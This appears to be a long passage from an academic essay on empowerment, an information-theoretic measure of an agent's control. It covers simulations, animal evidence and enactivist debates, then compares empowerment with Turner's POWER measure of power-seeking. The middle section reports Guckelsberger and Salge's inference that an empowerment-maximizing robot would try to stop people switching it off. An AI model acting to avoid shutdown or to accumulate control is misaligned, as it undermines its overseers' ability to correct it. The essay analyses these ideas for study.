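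Another proposal about people has not yet been tested against human data. *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law* (Trendafilov and Polani, 2019) suggests that people move their arms in the way that keeps average empowerment highest. In a simulated reach of 16 centimetres, average empowerment ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 bits across four speed profiles. But empowerment was highest with the arm at rest, so the proposal could at most explain how people reach for things, not why they do.

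### Twenty drives and a fruit fly

Animal experiments can compare more motives at once. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with realistic bodies on 20 intrinsic drives, including four versions of empowerment. They compared the simulated flies with recordings of nine real flies that walked on a ball in the dark with their heads fixed in place. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

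DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", was the drive that best matched both the behaviour and the brain activity. It rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart by what the agent senses. It also reproduced more of how individual flies differ in their turning than the other drives did.

This study separates control from curiosity better than the others, but the winning method, DIAYN, is only related to empowerment. Like the skill policy of Ji and colleagues, it increases something close to effective empowerment but does not send the agent to places where it would have more options. A fly fixed above a ball can't go to such places anyway, so its turns reveal little about which situations it would prefer.

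### Evolving a sensor

Klyubin and colleagues explored the evolutionary hypothesis with a simulation in 2008. An agent on an endless grid could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and a source emitted a signal that weakened with distance. The agent's sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions within ten cells of it in each direction. The sensor reported only which detector received the strongest signal, so it had at most 20 possible readings, or 4.32 bits. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, more than the sensor could distinguish, so the placement of the detectors mattered a great deal.

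An evolutionary algorithm searched for good placements. It started with five random sensors. In each of 1,000 generations, it produced offspring by adding or removing detectors at random, then kept the best five. A sensor's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus 0.001 for each detector.

When the agent started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were clusters of detectors, which showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells onwards, the best sensors were arcs, which showed only the direction of the source. Nobody had programmed this switch. Arcs had already appeared in the population at shorter distances, but they gave less empowerment there.

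In an earlier experiment, Klyubin and colleagues kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's possible moves instead. Many different sets of moves were equally good, so there was little selection for any particular one. They expect stronger selection in nature, where limbs and muscles take resources to build and maintain and have mechanical limits.

The simulation shows that one general criterion can produce different kinds of sensor in different surroundings and can give feedback long before an animal's death or reproduction would. It can't show that real evolution increases empowerment, because the algorithm selected for empowerment. Salge and colleagues propose a better test: evolve agents for some other objective and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

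### Animals that lose organs

The hypothesis must also account for evolution removing sensors and limbs. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, have lived in dark caves for so long that they have lost their eyes. Salge and colleagues cite fish in perpetual darkness as support for their view, since eyes that detect nothing do not increase empowerment.

This reply works for cavefish, but it relies on eyes being a burden as well as on empowerment. A fish that maximized only empowerment would have no reason to keep or lose useless eyes. In the sensor simulation, a small penalty for each detector represented this burden. Ordinary natural selection also predicts that animals will lose burdensome organs they don't use, and harmful mutations can build up in eyes that no longer matter. Cavefish are therefore compatible with the hypothesis but provide little evidence for it.

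Parasites are a harder case. *Sacculina* is a barnacle whose larva swims freely and senses its surroundings. The adult female has no legs or eyes and grows through the body of a crab as a network of roots. Legs would be of little use inside a crab, just as eyes are of little use in a cave. But *Sacculina*'s ancestors lived outside crabs, and the move inside left the adult able to do and sense far less. It is well adapted, but its empowerment is almost certainly lower than its ancestors' was.

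The crab tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own, but any control this gives the parasite probably adds little to its empowerment. Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can sense, and an adult *Sacculina* can probably sense very little of what the crab does. A few parasites can't refute the hypothesis if it concerns an average over many species, as Polani's version does. However, parasitism is very common, and nobody has measured the average.

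The remaining reply is that evolution increases empowerment minus a penalty for the energy that organs use. Suppose legs give an animal 2 bits of empowerment. Evolution should keep them if the penalty is 1 bit and remove them if it is 3 bits. A theorist who sets the penalty after seeing which organs disappeared can explain any loss. To predict losses, biologists would have to measure the control an organ provides and the energy it uses, and decide how many bits a unit of energy is worth before they look at which organs the species has lost.

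## Whether an empowerment maximizer has a concern of its own to continue

An agent that keeps its options open doesn't necessarily have a stake in its own existence, even if natural selection favours animals that behave this way. A programmer can write the drive into a simulated agent in a few lines of code. A critic such as Jonas would say that nothing matters to that agent, just as it doesn't matter to a torpedo whether it hits its target. In 2016 Guckelsberger and Salge argued that, under certain conditions, things would matter to it. They judged empowerment by the enactive school's requirements for an artificial agent to have goals of its own.

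### Two demands on an artificial agent

Froese and Ziemke state these demands as two design principles. The first, constitutive autonomy, requires that a system be able to generate its own identity at some level of description, which in practice means organizational closure under precarious conditions. A system without this has no goals of its own. The second, adaptivity, requires that the system actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a limit beyond which it cannot go on. Otherwise, every event that doesn't destroy the system is equally good for it. Froese and Ziemke consider both principles necessary for sense-making, their term for the way an organism evaluates events by how they affect its own continuation, but they do not claim that the two are sufficient.

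Froese and Ziemke also argue that the limit has to come from the system itself. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that moves on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off, and counted it as cognitive as long as it managed this. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add another rule, such as staying on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive the moment it crossed the middle, although crossing makes a difference only to the experimenter.

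The demand for autonomy also restricts how an agent can come about. Froese and Ziemke want designers to create surroundings in which an agent forms and maintains itself, rather than build the agent directly. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI. The requirement excludes hand-designed robots. It also excludes robots produced by an evolutionary algorithm, because the algorithm needs ready-made individuals to select from. Froese and Ziemke do not think a designer can avoid the problem by adding a "value system", a component that scores the robot's situation as good or bad, since this only makes the connection between sensors and motors more complicated.

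Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is intrinsic enough to meet the demand, and so is not just one more value system, because it depends only on what the agent's own body can do and sense. Nobody has to label a sensor reading as "hunger" or "danger". The robot on the table shows that this is an advantage. If a fall would break the robot, its empowerment would be zero on the floor and the same on both halves of the table. The measure therefore distinguishes the limit that affects the robot from the one the experimenter made up.

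### From control to concern

Guckelsberger and Salge's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent with zero empowerment can no longer maintain itself by its own actions, so zero empowerment marks its viability boundary.
2. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also preserves its ability to keep it above zero. This is a self-referential process in which the agent maintains its own organization, so the agent is organizationally closed.
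3. An agent that maximizes its empowerment distinguishes situations that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts accordingly. This is adaptivity.
4. If such an agent is precarious, it meets both demands, and the relevance that empowerment assigns to things around it is genuine concern.

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that the conclusion depends on Froese and Ziemke being right about what concern requires. They examined only whether an empowerment maximizer can meet the two demands, not whether meeting them is sufficient for a mind.

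### Whether zero empowerment is death

The argument for treating zero empowerment as the viability boundary is that a precarious agent has to obtain energy and materials, so it must be able to affect its surroundings and perceive the results. Once it loses this ability, its internal processes run down and only outside help can save it. Guckelsberger and Salge think empowerment indicates viability better than any single bodily variable does. For example, a robot that is off may have a full battery, but in their view its empowerment must be zero.

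An anaesthetized dog is a counterexample. For an hour it can't act, so it can't affect what it senses, and its empowerment is zero. But its heart and lungs keep working, its body clears the drug, and it wakes up. It regains its empowerment through processes that involve neither behaviour nor perception.

One could reply that the horizon was too short. Suppose the earlier agent on a line is under anaesthetic for the next five steps. Its two-step empowerment is zero. With a horizon of seven steps, its first five actions do nothing, but the last two can take it to any of five positions, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. A long enough horizon therefore distinguishes a sleeping dog from a dead one, but the boundary between life and death then depends on the horizon the modeller chooses.

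Another reply is to calculate empowerment at a different level. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that this can be done for parts of an agent as well as for the whole. If the heart counts as an actuator and the pressure receptors in the arteries count as sensors, the sleeping dog still has some empowerment. But to choose the right level, the modeller already has to know which processes keep the dog alive, and empowerment was supposed to replace that knowledge.

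Paralysis separates control from concern even more clearly. In an experiment published in 1947, the American anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with curare, a drug that stops the muscles from working, while they ventilated his lungs. He stayed conscious and later described a feeling of choking. He could do nothing about his situation, but it clearly mattered to him. His concern may have come from a lifetime of having control, as a defender might say, but that would still mean concern can continue after control has gone.

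Dormant spores raise a different problem. When food runs out, some bacteria turn into spores with almost no metabolism, which can last for years and start growing again when nutrients return. A spore has almost no empowerment unless the horizon extends beyond its dormancy. Guckelsberger and Salge could say that it needs outside help, because nutrients have to reach it. Biologists still call it viable, because it can resume growing once they arrive. Spores are also a problem for Jonas, who held that an organism must stay active to exist.

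An animal can also keep its control after it is no longer viable. A rat that has eaten a fatal dose of slow-acting poison may run about and feed for days. It crossed the viability boundary when it swallowed the poison, but its empowerment over the next few minutes is the same as before.

Guckelsberger and Salge themselves use the example of a robot that somebody switches off. They distinguish zero empowerment, which means that an agent can't recover without help, from "information-theoretic death", a complete loss of organization that no help can reverse. They accept that switching off an ordinary robot does little harm, but argue that the robot will eventually decay if nobody switches it on again. This is true, but a robot that can't repair itself also decays while it is on, so switching it off doesn't start the decay. Guckelsberger and Salge also infer that a robot that maintains its empowerment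 would try to stop people from switching it off. This could be true even if being off is not a kind of death.

The claim that a robot can't be off without losing its empowerment faces a further difficulty, because empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, describes only the "empty shell" of the body. If a technician erased a robot's control program but left the motors and sensors powered, the body could still do everything it could do before, so its empowerment would be unchanged. A robot that followed the greedy rule would therefore have no reason to protect the program that makes it follow the rule.

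Zero empowerment is better described as helplessness. It is very dangerous for an animal that has to find food or escape predators, but an animal can be in either state, helpless or dying, without being in the other.

### Whether guarding control amounts to self-production

A delivery drone that maximizes its empowerment would return to its charging pad before its battery runs down and keep away from walls that could break its rotors. These actions would preserve its ability to take them again. Guckelsberger and Salge identify this self-referential process with organizational closure. But the drone produces none of its own parts. A factory made them, and a technician has to replace a bearing when it wears out.

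A defender could look for closure in the drone's activities instead of its parts. Charging lets the drone fly, and flying brings it back to the pad. Each activity supports the other and would stop without it, which comes close to the definition of operational closure that Kiverstein and colleagues use. But if the cycle stops, the drone remains intact and a fresh battery is enough to restart it, whereas a mammal's heart and lungs begin to die when its circulation stops. A person who keeps a job to pay for the car they drive to work is also in a self-supporting cycle, but the job and the car don't produce each other.

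Guckelsberger and Salge have a better argument, which is that a controller that regulates only the drone's energy level leaves the rest of the machine unprotected. Empowerment depends on the battery, rotors and sensors together, so an agent that maintains it has a reason to protect all of them. Froese and Ziemke see a similar advantage in organisms. Ordinary homeostasis protects a few essential variables but not the mechanism that regulates them, whereas a system that maintains its own organization protects both. They call this holistic robustness, and the drone has it to some degree.

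A drone that maximizes empowerment may not protect all its parts. If it has two cameras that always show the same picture, losing one doesn't reduce the number of results it can distinguish, so its empowerment stays the same. It therefore has no reason to protect the spare unless the other camera might fail within the horizon. Even a drone that protected every part would only be preserving what somebody else had made.

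A second use of empowerment fits the enactive demand better. Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that researchers could use it to choose the conditions in which a self-maintaining agent might emerge. They would look for surroundings that give rise to regulating processes that behave much like empowerment maximization, without specifying which variables those processes should regulate. This follows Froese and Ziemke's rule against building the agent directly. But any closure would come from the processes that emerge, and empowerment would only help researchers find the right conditions.

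### Whether maximizing is the same as regulating

Empowerment is more useful for explaining adaptivity, because it comes in degrees. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge in a strong wind. The agent is either intact or destroyed, never injured, but it can still treat the edge as worse than the middle because the wind is more likely to blow it off there.

Suppose the bridge has a safe lane and an edge lane, and at each step the agent can stay in its lane or switch to the other. In the safe lane, it can bring about two distinguishable results, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the edge lane, a gust blows it off one time in four, whatever it does. Its action therefore affects the result only three times in four, and its empowerment is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 bits. The agent prefers the safe lane, although it has been given no penalty for falling.

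Guckelsberger and Salge conclude more generally from the bridge that adaptivity is extremely useful for sense-making, but not strictly necessary. Di Paolo had assumed that an adaptive system can survive a range of disturbances, so its condition can worsen before it dies. Guckelsberger and Salge think a chance of future destruction can play the same role, even in an agent that would disintegrate at the first disturbance.

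The outcome changes if two bells hang within reach of the edge lane, and the agent can ring either of them instead of staying silent or switching lanes. Its actions there now have four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 bits, more than the 1 bit of the safe lane. An agent that follows the greedy rule moves to the edge and stays until a gust blows it off, which takes four steps on average. An adaptive system in Di Paolo's sense would move away from the edge, since the bells don't make the edge safer.

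This also counts against the claim that keeping empowerment above zero is just a special case of maximizing it, because the two aims can require opposite actions. An agent with only the first aim would stay in the safe lane, while the maximizer takes the risk, like the robot at the plank.

Organisms also keep many quantities between a lower and an upper limit. A person can die from too little water or too much, and the kidneys respond to both. Maximizing a quantity sets no upper limit on it. Guckelsberger and Salge can reply that an agent needs a working body to have any control, so maximizing empowerment includes keeping water and temperature within bounds. They describe empowerment as a "meta-variable" that several homeostatic processes could jointly maintain. This answers the objection if harm to the body lowers the agent's empowerment early enough for the agent to act. But in the earlier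 example of an agent with a limited store of energy, empowerment stayed level until food was nearly out of reach.

An empowerment maximizer also differs from an adaptive system in what it has to know. According to Froese and Ziemke, an adaptive system needs no independent knowledge of its surroundings and only has to monitor how much effort it takes to keep itself going. An empowerment maximizer has to estimate what its actions would do in situations it has not yet reached. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge this and mention Mohamed and Rezende's neural network, which learns such estimates from past experience without an explicit model of the world. A swimming bacterium, the usual example of adaptivity, compares recent concentrations of a chemical and does not need to estimate how many different futures it could bring about.

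Guckelsberger and Salge regard constant maximizing as an improvement on Di Paolo's definition, which requires a system to regulate itself only in some circumstances. An empowerment maximizer keeps seeking more empowerment even when no danger is near. This could help it build up a margin of safety, but on the bridge the same behavior draws the agent away from the safe lane.

### What the agent has to lose

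The agent on the endless grid with a pushable box had up to 7.79 bits of empowerment when it was close to the box. If it maximized empowerment, it would go to the box and stay near it. By Jonas's standard, the box still doesn't matter to the agent, however high its empowerment, because the agent can't starve, break or die and would exist in exactly the same way if it never moved.

Guckelsberger and Salge concede that empowerment maximization does not make an agent precarious. The precariousness has to come from the agent's dependence on its surroundings, or a designer has to add it. They claim only that once the agent is precarious, empowerment becomes "grounded in the maintenance of its identity". If they are right, precariousness explains why anything matters to the agent, and empowerment affects only how much each thing matters.

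A programmer could try to supply the missing precariousness by giving the agent a store of energy and a rule that it dies when the store is empty, as in Guckelsberger and Polani's simulation of scarce food. This is probably not precariousness in Jonas's sense, because a simulated agent is a record in a computer's memory, which stays there until an instruction changes it. The agent does nothing to keep that record in place, and it can die only because the programmer wrote a rule for its death.

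Enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous. Froese and Ziemke leave the question open and treat simulations as tools for understanding theories. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) analyse precariousness by distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate all three with a glider from the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. It has to re-form from different cells as it moves, and a collision with another pattern can destroy it.

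A glider is closer to a living thing in this respect than a stored record is. But the fixed rules allow it only one course of action, so its empowerment is always zero unless a modeller picks some of its cells as "actuators" and switches them from outside. Neither empowerment nor precariousness implies the other, since the agent with the box has plenty of empowerment without being precarious, and the glider is precarious in some sense but has no empowerment.

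Guckelsberger and Salge also concede that their argument presupposes a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. One can calculate empowerment for any such boundary. The "agent" could be the drone alone, the drone with its charging pad, or a single rotor with its motor, and each choice gives a different value. A cell creates its own boundary by producing a membrane, but Guckelsberger and Salge admit that they have not shown that an empowerment maximizer creates one for itself. According to Froese and Ziemke, there is not yet a way to test for this outside biology.

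This concession matters here because an agent can be concerned with its own continuation only if something determines what counts as the agent continuing. Organizational closure was meant to do this. If the modeller draws the boundary instead, the modeller also decides whose continuation is at stake.

### A robot dog and a book

Guckelsberger and Salge's claim that empowerment makes features of the world relevant to an agent has a precedent in a robot experiment. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues put an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a desk. Every two seconds it performed one action, tilting its head to a random angle, and an infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. At intervals the researchers placed a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. The experiment lasted 1,000 actions, or about 33 minutes.

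The book changed how tilting the head affected the sensor. An agent that knows whether the book is there can therefore have more empowerment than one that doesn't, just as an agent gains from knowing the position of a hidden switch. The researchers wanted to find out whether a simple memory would let the robot work out if the book was there, using only its own actions and sensor readings.

The memory was a machine with two internal states. Its next state depended on its current state, the robot's action and the sensor reading. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the machine that raised empowerment the most. The researchers penalized machines whose state was correlated with the robot's actions, because such a correlation could make the empowerment estimate from a short recording misleading.

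They repeated the search for every combination of 2 to 15 categories of action and 2 to 15 categories of reading. Empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits with no information about the book, from 0.61 to 2.15 bits for an observer who knew whether the book was there, and from 0.56 to 2.15 bits with the best two-state machines. Where knowing about the book raised empowerment significantly, the machines tended to achieve most of the gain, and their states reflected whether the book was present.

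Klyubin and colleagues suggest that this gives the robot's actions a rudimentary kind of "meaning" (their quotation marks). The experiment shows that empowerment can pick out a feature of the world that affects what a particular body can do. It would not have picked out a book behind the robot, because that book would not have changed the effect of tilting the head.

But for the robot, nothing depended on the book. The robot moved at random and did not maximize empowerment. The researchers evolved the machines from its recorded data, and the robot never used them to decide what to do. Kiverstein and colleagues think that meaning comes from an organism's needs and history, and that a statistical correlation between the organism and its environment is not enough. By that standard, the book meant nothing to the robot, even though the machine carried information about the book.

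The experiment also shows that this kind of relevance can be narrow. A person standing silently behind the robot, about to switch it off, would have been irrelevant by this measure until they acted, because their presence would not have changed the effect that tilting the robot's head had two seconds later.

### Control as a means or an end

A more general objection is that empowerment's inventors treat control as a means. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's future fitness. Klyubin and colleagues make a similar point about the pole on the cart. Keeping the pole upright is valuable here because it prepares the agent for goals it doesn't have yet. The agent can easily let an upright pole fall to the right if that later becomes its goal, but it can't raise a pole that has already fallen.

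Control could matter to an agent for its own sake even if the drive for it arose as a proxy for survival. Salge and colleagues compare such proxies to pain. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it hurts, without working out how a burn would affect its chances of survival. Pain evolved because it helped animals survive, but it matters no less to the animal for that reason, and a drive for control could be just as real to an agent that had one.

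A drive for control would still not be a concern to continue. In Jonas's account, control is useful to an organism because it helps the organism go on existing. An empowerment maximizer instead stays alive because death would end its control.

An empowerment maximizer may refuse to give up control even when it must do so to survive. Suppose the agent on the line has an illness that will kill it in 20 steps, and an operation would cure it but put it under anaesthetic for five steps. An agent that wanted to continue would accept at once. An empowerment maximizer with a horizon of seven steps refuses, because refusing lets it reach 15 positions, which gives it 3.91 bits. If it accepted, only its last two actions would have any effect, which would give it 2.32 bits. It accepts only when death comes within its horizon, because refusing is then worth zero. With a horizon of five steps or fewer,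 it never has a reason to accept, because it has no empowerment under anaesthetic either.

People sometimes refuse treatment that would prolong their lives but leave them dependent on others. Such people evidently value control for its own sake. But their choice also shows that wanting control and wanting to stay alive are different concerns, which can conflict.

### Particular needs

Empowerment also treats all distinguishable results alike, whereas an organism needs particular things. In a deterministic world, a thirsty animal that can reach eight empty burrows has 3 bits of empowerment, while one that can reach two burrows and two waterholes has only 2 bits. With a short horizon, the first animal's position therefore scores higher, although the second animal's is better. Counting results is only one way to rank sets of options, and it doesn't account for how well each option meets the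 animal's needs.

The usual reply is to extend the horizon, since an animal that finds no water will soon lose its other options. This makes water count, but only because the modeller has included the animal's need for water in the description of its world. Two bacteria might swim and sense in the same way, though only one can digest lactose. Over a few seconds, a patch of lactose affects their empowerment equally. A modeller has to know about their metabolisms to predict that the lactose will eventually help only one of them, and metabolism is where enactivists already locate the lactose's significance.

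Kiverstein and colleagues look for a source of particular needs that would be easier to build than a metabolism. They accept that researchers have struggled to make artificial agents that physically produce themselves. Following an earlier proposal by Di Paolo, they suggest giving robots the ability to form habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning depends on neural, muscular and environmental processes, which in turn depend on the person repeating the habit. The habit is precarious because it fades if the person stops. Kiverstein and colleagues call a self-sustaining network of such habits sensorimotor autonomy, which they think could give a robot norms of its own. Situations would be good or bad for the robot depending on whether they helped sustain its habits.

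Unlike empowerment, their proposal gives the agent something specific to lose, namely a habit. A smoker may go out in the rain for a cigarette even though it adds nothing to what they can do and damages their health. An empowerment maximizer would drop any habit as soon as it found a position with more options. But smoking shows that a concern to sustain a habit is not a concern to stay alive either.

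Kiverstein and colleagues use the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, to model sensorimotor autonomy mathematically. The principle describes organisms as keeping themselves in states that are normal for their kind. Other enactivists have objected to it, and two of their objections are also useful tests for empowerment.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics of the free energy principle fits only systems in which agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas a real agent regulates its relationship with the environment. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the equations are idealizations, which a system may violate for a time and still follow on average. Empowerment does better on this point because it is defined in one direction, from the agent's actions to its sensors.

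Di Paolo and colleagues object that the range of states open to an organism changes over its history, as in metamorphosis, and that the free energy principle can't capture this. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system which balances exploring with pursuing its goals would have to keep reorganizing itself, although they admit that nobody has yet built the formal models to show it. The objection is a bigger problem for empowerment. One can calculate empowerment for a caterpillar and for the butterfly it becomes, and the butterfly may well have more. But the caterpillar must first become a pupa, which can do little more than wriggle for a week or more, so a caterpillar that maximized its empowerment over the next few minutes would never pupate.

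## Empowerment and POWER: two measures of control compared

One can also measure an agent's control by how well it would do across many possible goals. Money, for example, helps with many goals, and being locked up hinders most of them. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) turned this idea into a measure called POWER, which he used in theorems about the actions that suit most goals. A 2021 version of the paper, written with four colleagues, extends the measure to worlds where actions have uncertain results.

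### The definition of POWER

The modeller first chooses a probability distribution over reward functions. The POWER of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions R from that distribution. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from s under R, so the calculation assumes that the agent knows the reward function and pursues it perfectly. R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it. The other rewards start one step later and all carry at least one factor of γ, which the division by γ removes. Finally, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step.

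If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. The agent can never leave a terminal state, so it collects the same reward r forever, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r, which is 1/2 on average.

An agent that can move to either of two terminal states picks the one with the higher reward. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher of the two is 2/3 on average, so the agent's POWER is 2/3. With k terminal states to choose from, it is k/(k + 1).

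Turner compares this choice of two with a state where the agent must wait one step before choosing among three terminal states. The POWER of the waiting state is 1/2 + γ/4, which is more than the 2/3 for the choice of two only if γ is above 2/3. A farsighted agent therefore does better to wait for the third option.

No state has a POWER below the average reward, and a state with only one possible future has a POWER equal to it. If the modeller treats death as a terminal state like any other, a dead agent has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of 0 bits. The 1/2 also depends on the reward distribution. If high rewards are more likely, so that a draw falls below x with probability x², a terminal state has a POWER of 2/3 and a choice between two terminal states has a POWER of 4/5.

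### Bits against value

When an agent can go straight to any of several terminal states, the two measures rank its position in the same way, by the number of those states:

| States to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.91 |
| 20 | 4.32 bits | 0.95 |

Doubling the options always adds 1 bit of empowerment, but it adds less and less POWER, because the best of ten draws is usually close to 1. This affects how much risk an agent takes. Suppose an agent can have four options for certain, or toss a coin for either one option or 32. The toss has higher expected empowerment (2.5 bits against 2) but lower expected POWER (0.73 against 0.80), so an agent that maximizes empowerment accepts it and one that maximizes POWER declines.

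Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment more steeply than POWER. The robot whose moves left or right fail one time in ten has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If both positions are terminal, its POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63, so it keeps four fifths of its advantage over an agent with no choice.

The measures also treat time differently. With a horizon of one step, the waiting state in Turner's example has 0 bits of empowerment, while a state that offers an immediate choice of two has 1 bit. With any longer horizon, the waiting state has 1.58 bits. POWER instead changes gradually as γ rises.

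Empowerment depends on what the agent senses, whereas POWER depends on the state of the world. An agent that pushes a box it can't sense gains no empowerment, but it gains POWER, because some reward functions depend on where the box is. POWER also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms has a POWER of 2/3. If each room has a lamp and the modeller counts "lamp on" and "lamp off" as separate states, its POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

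Both measures assume that the agent finds its best options. As Turner points out, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. He imagines a state with an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to one terminal state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent there has a POWER of 3/4 and an empowerment of 1.58 bits, although it will almost certainly never find the first two actions. Turner proposes replacing the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually use. The agent's POWER is then 1/2 until it discovers one of those two actions.

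### Cases where empowerment misjudges control

Turner argues in an appendix that empowerment can mismeasure control. He objects that measures that count reachable states ignore whether an agent can stay in them. Suppose an agent can enter a waiting room or a hall, and can never leave the hall. In one building it can stay in the waiting room, and in another it must move to the hall after one step. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whereas POWER at γ = 0.9 is 0.67 in the first and 0.52 in the second. A longer horizon solves this problem, since two-step empowerment is 1 bit in the first building and 0 in the second.

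Empowerment can keep alternating between two values however long the horizon, because it can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, suppose an agent starts at a hub with two spokes and has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be at the end of either spoke, which gives 1 bit. After an even number it is always back at the hub, which gives 0 bits.

Turner's other example compares two worlds in which an agent passes through an intermediate state before reaching a final one. For instance, a traveller can have lunch in a western or an eastern town and then spend the night in a western or an eastern town. On the first road network, each lunch town has a road only to the overnight town on its own side. On the second, each has roads to both. A traveller who wants lunch in the west and a bed in the east can have both only on the second network. But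 empowerment is 1 bit on either network at every horizon, because the traveller can reach either of two towns for lunch and either of two for the night.

These worlds are deterministic and the traveller learns nothing by looking, so closed-loop empowerment doesn't help by itself. The important choice is which part of the future counts as the result. Ji and colleagues use the state at a random stopping time, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path. The table applies their definitions, with γ = 0.9 where needed.

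| Measure | Hub with two spokes | First road network | Second road network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the state after n steps | 1 or 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over the state at a random time | 0.47 bits | 0.90 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Empowerment over the whole path | 1 more bit every two steps | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The random stopping time removes the alternation at the hub but still gives both road networks the same score. Counting whole paths distinguishes the networks, and Turner suggests a correction of this kind, but counting paths also includes differences that no goal requires. An agent that can walk freely between two rooms has 1,024 possible paths over ten steps, or 10 bits. Its POWER is only 2/3, because under any reward function its best plan is to go to the better room and stay there.

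POWER has a limitation here too, because its scores for the two road networks become equal as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Lunch then has almost no weight compared with a night that never ends.

### Whether the worth of the options should count

Economists have had a similar argument about freedom of choice. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by how much freedom they offer:

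- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that only ranking sets of options by size satisfies three conditions: all single-option sets rank equally, a set of two options ranks above either option alone, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. For example, tea alone ranks equally with coffee alone, so if milk is added as another choice, tea or milk ranks equally with coffee or milk. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. In a deterministic world, empowerment gives the same ranking, except that it counts only results the agent can tell apart.

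Amartya Sen objected that freedom also depends on what the options are worth to the person who has them. If only their number mattered, three dreadful options would offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. The same objection applies to scoring the thirsty animal higher among eight empty burrows than near two burrows and two waterholes.

POWER values a set of options by the best one in it, but this can answer Sen's objection only if the reward distribution favours some states over others. If the rewards for all states are independent draws from the same distribution, the average treats every state alike and POWER again ranks the sets by their number of options. The eight burrows then have a POWER of 8/9 and the mixed set has 4/5. To reverse the ranking, the modeller has to make water worth more. If rewards for burrows range from 0 to 1/2 and rewards for waterholes from 1/2 to 1, the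 eight burrows have 4/9 and the mixed set has 5/6. The 2021 version of POWER allows such distributions, but the modeller has to know what the animal needs, as with homeostasis.

The economist David Kreps had already valued sets of options in this way in 1979, by averaging the value of the best option over the tastes a person might later have. Having more options is then useful because people don't know what they will want. Sen thought that choice could also matter in itself, since a person who fasts when food is available is doing something different from a person who has no food. POWER differs between these two cases only because it averages over goals that the person fasting doesn't have. If it were calculated from that person's actual goal alone, taking the food away wouldn't change it.

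### Why empowered states suit later tasks

Salge and colleagues proposed that empowerment would produce behaviour useful for a range of goals, even though its formula includes none. Ji and colleagues have proved this for some worlds. Their explanation starts with the centrality of empowered states, which they also express in terms of time. In a hall with eight exits, an agent that picks exits at random needs eight tries on average to get into a particular room, while one that commits to the right exit needs one. An agent's empowerment in the hall is therefore log₂ 8 − log₂ 1, or 3 bits. In any world with separate, countable states, empowerment is the average time saved in this way, measured on a logarithmic scale.

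Doorways score highly because the direction an agent takes there decides which part of the world it soon reaches. In a grid divided by a wall with a door, empowerment was high at the door and at the centre of each half when γ was 0.5, and highest at the door when γ was 0.95. In another grid, a key gave access to parts of a room that were otherwise closed. The agent fetched the key first and then went to the middle of the room, so the central state was being in the middle of the room with the key.

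The theorem about later tasks concerns an agent that has learned a set of skills, then finds out the reward function and picks the skill that suits it best. The reward for each state is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. In the simplest case its variance is the number of states. The theorem is

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

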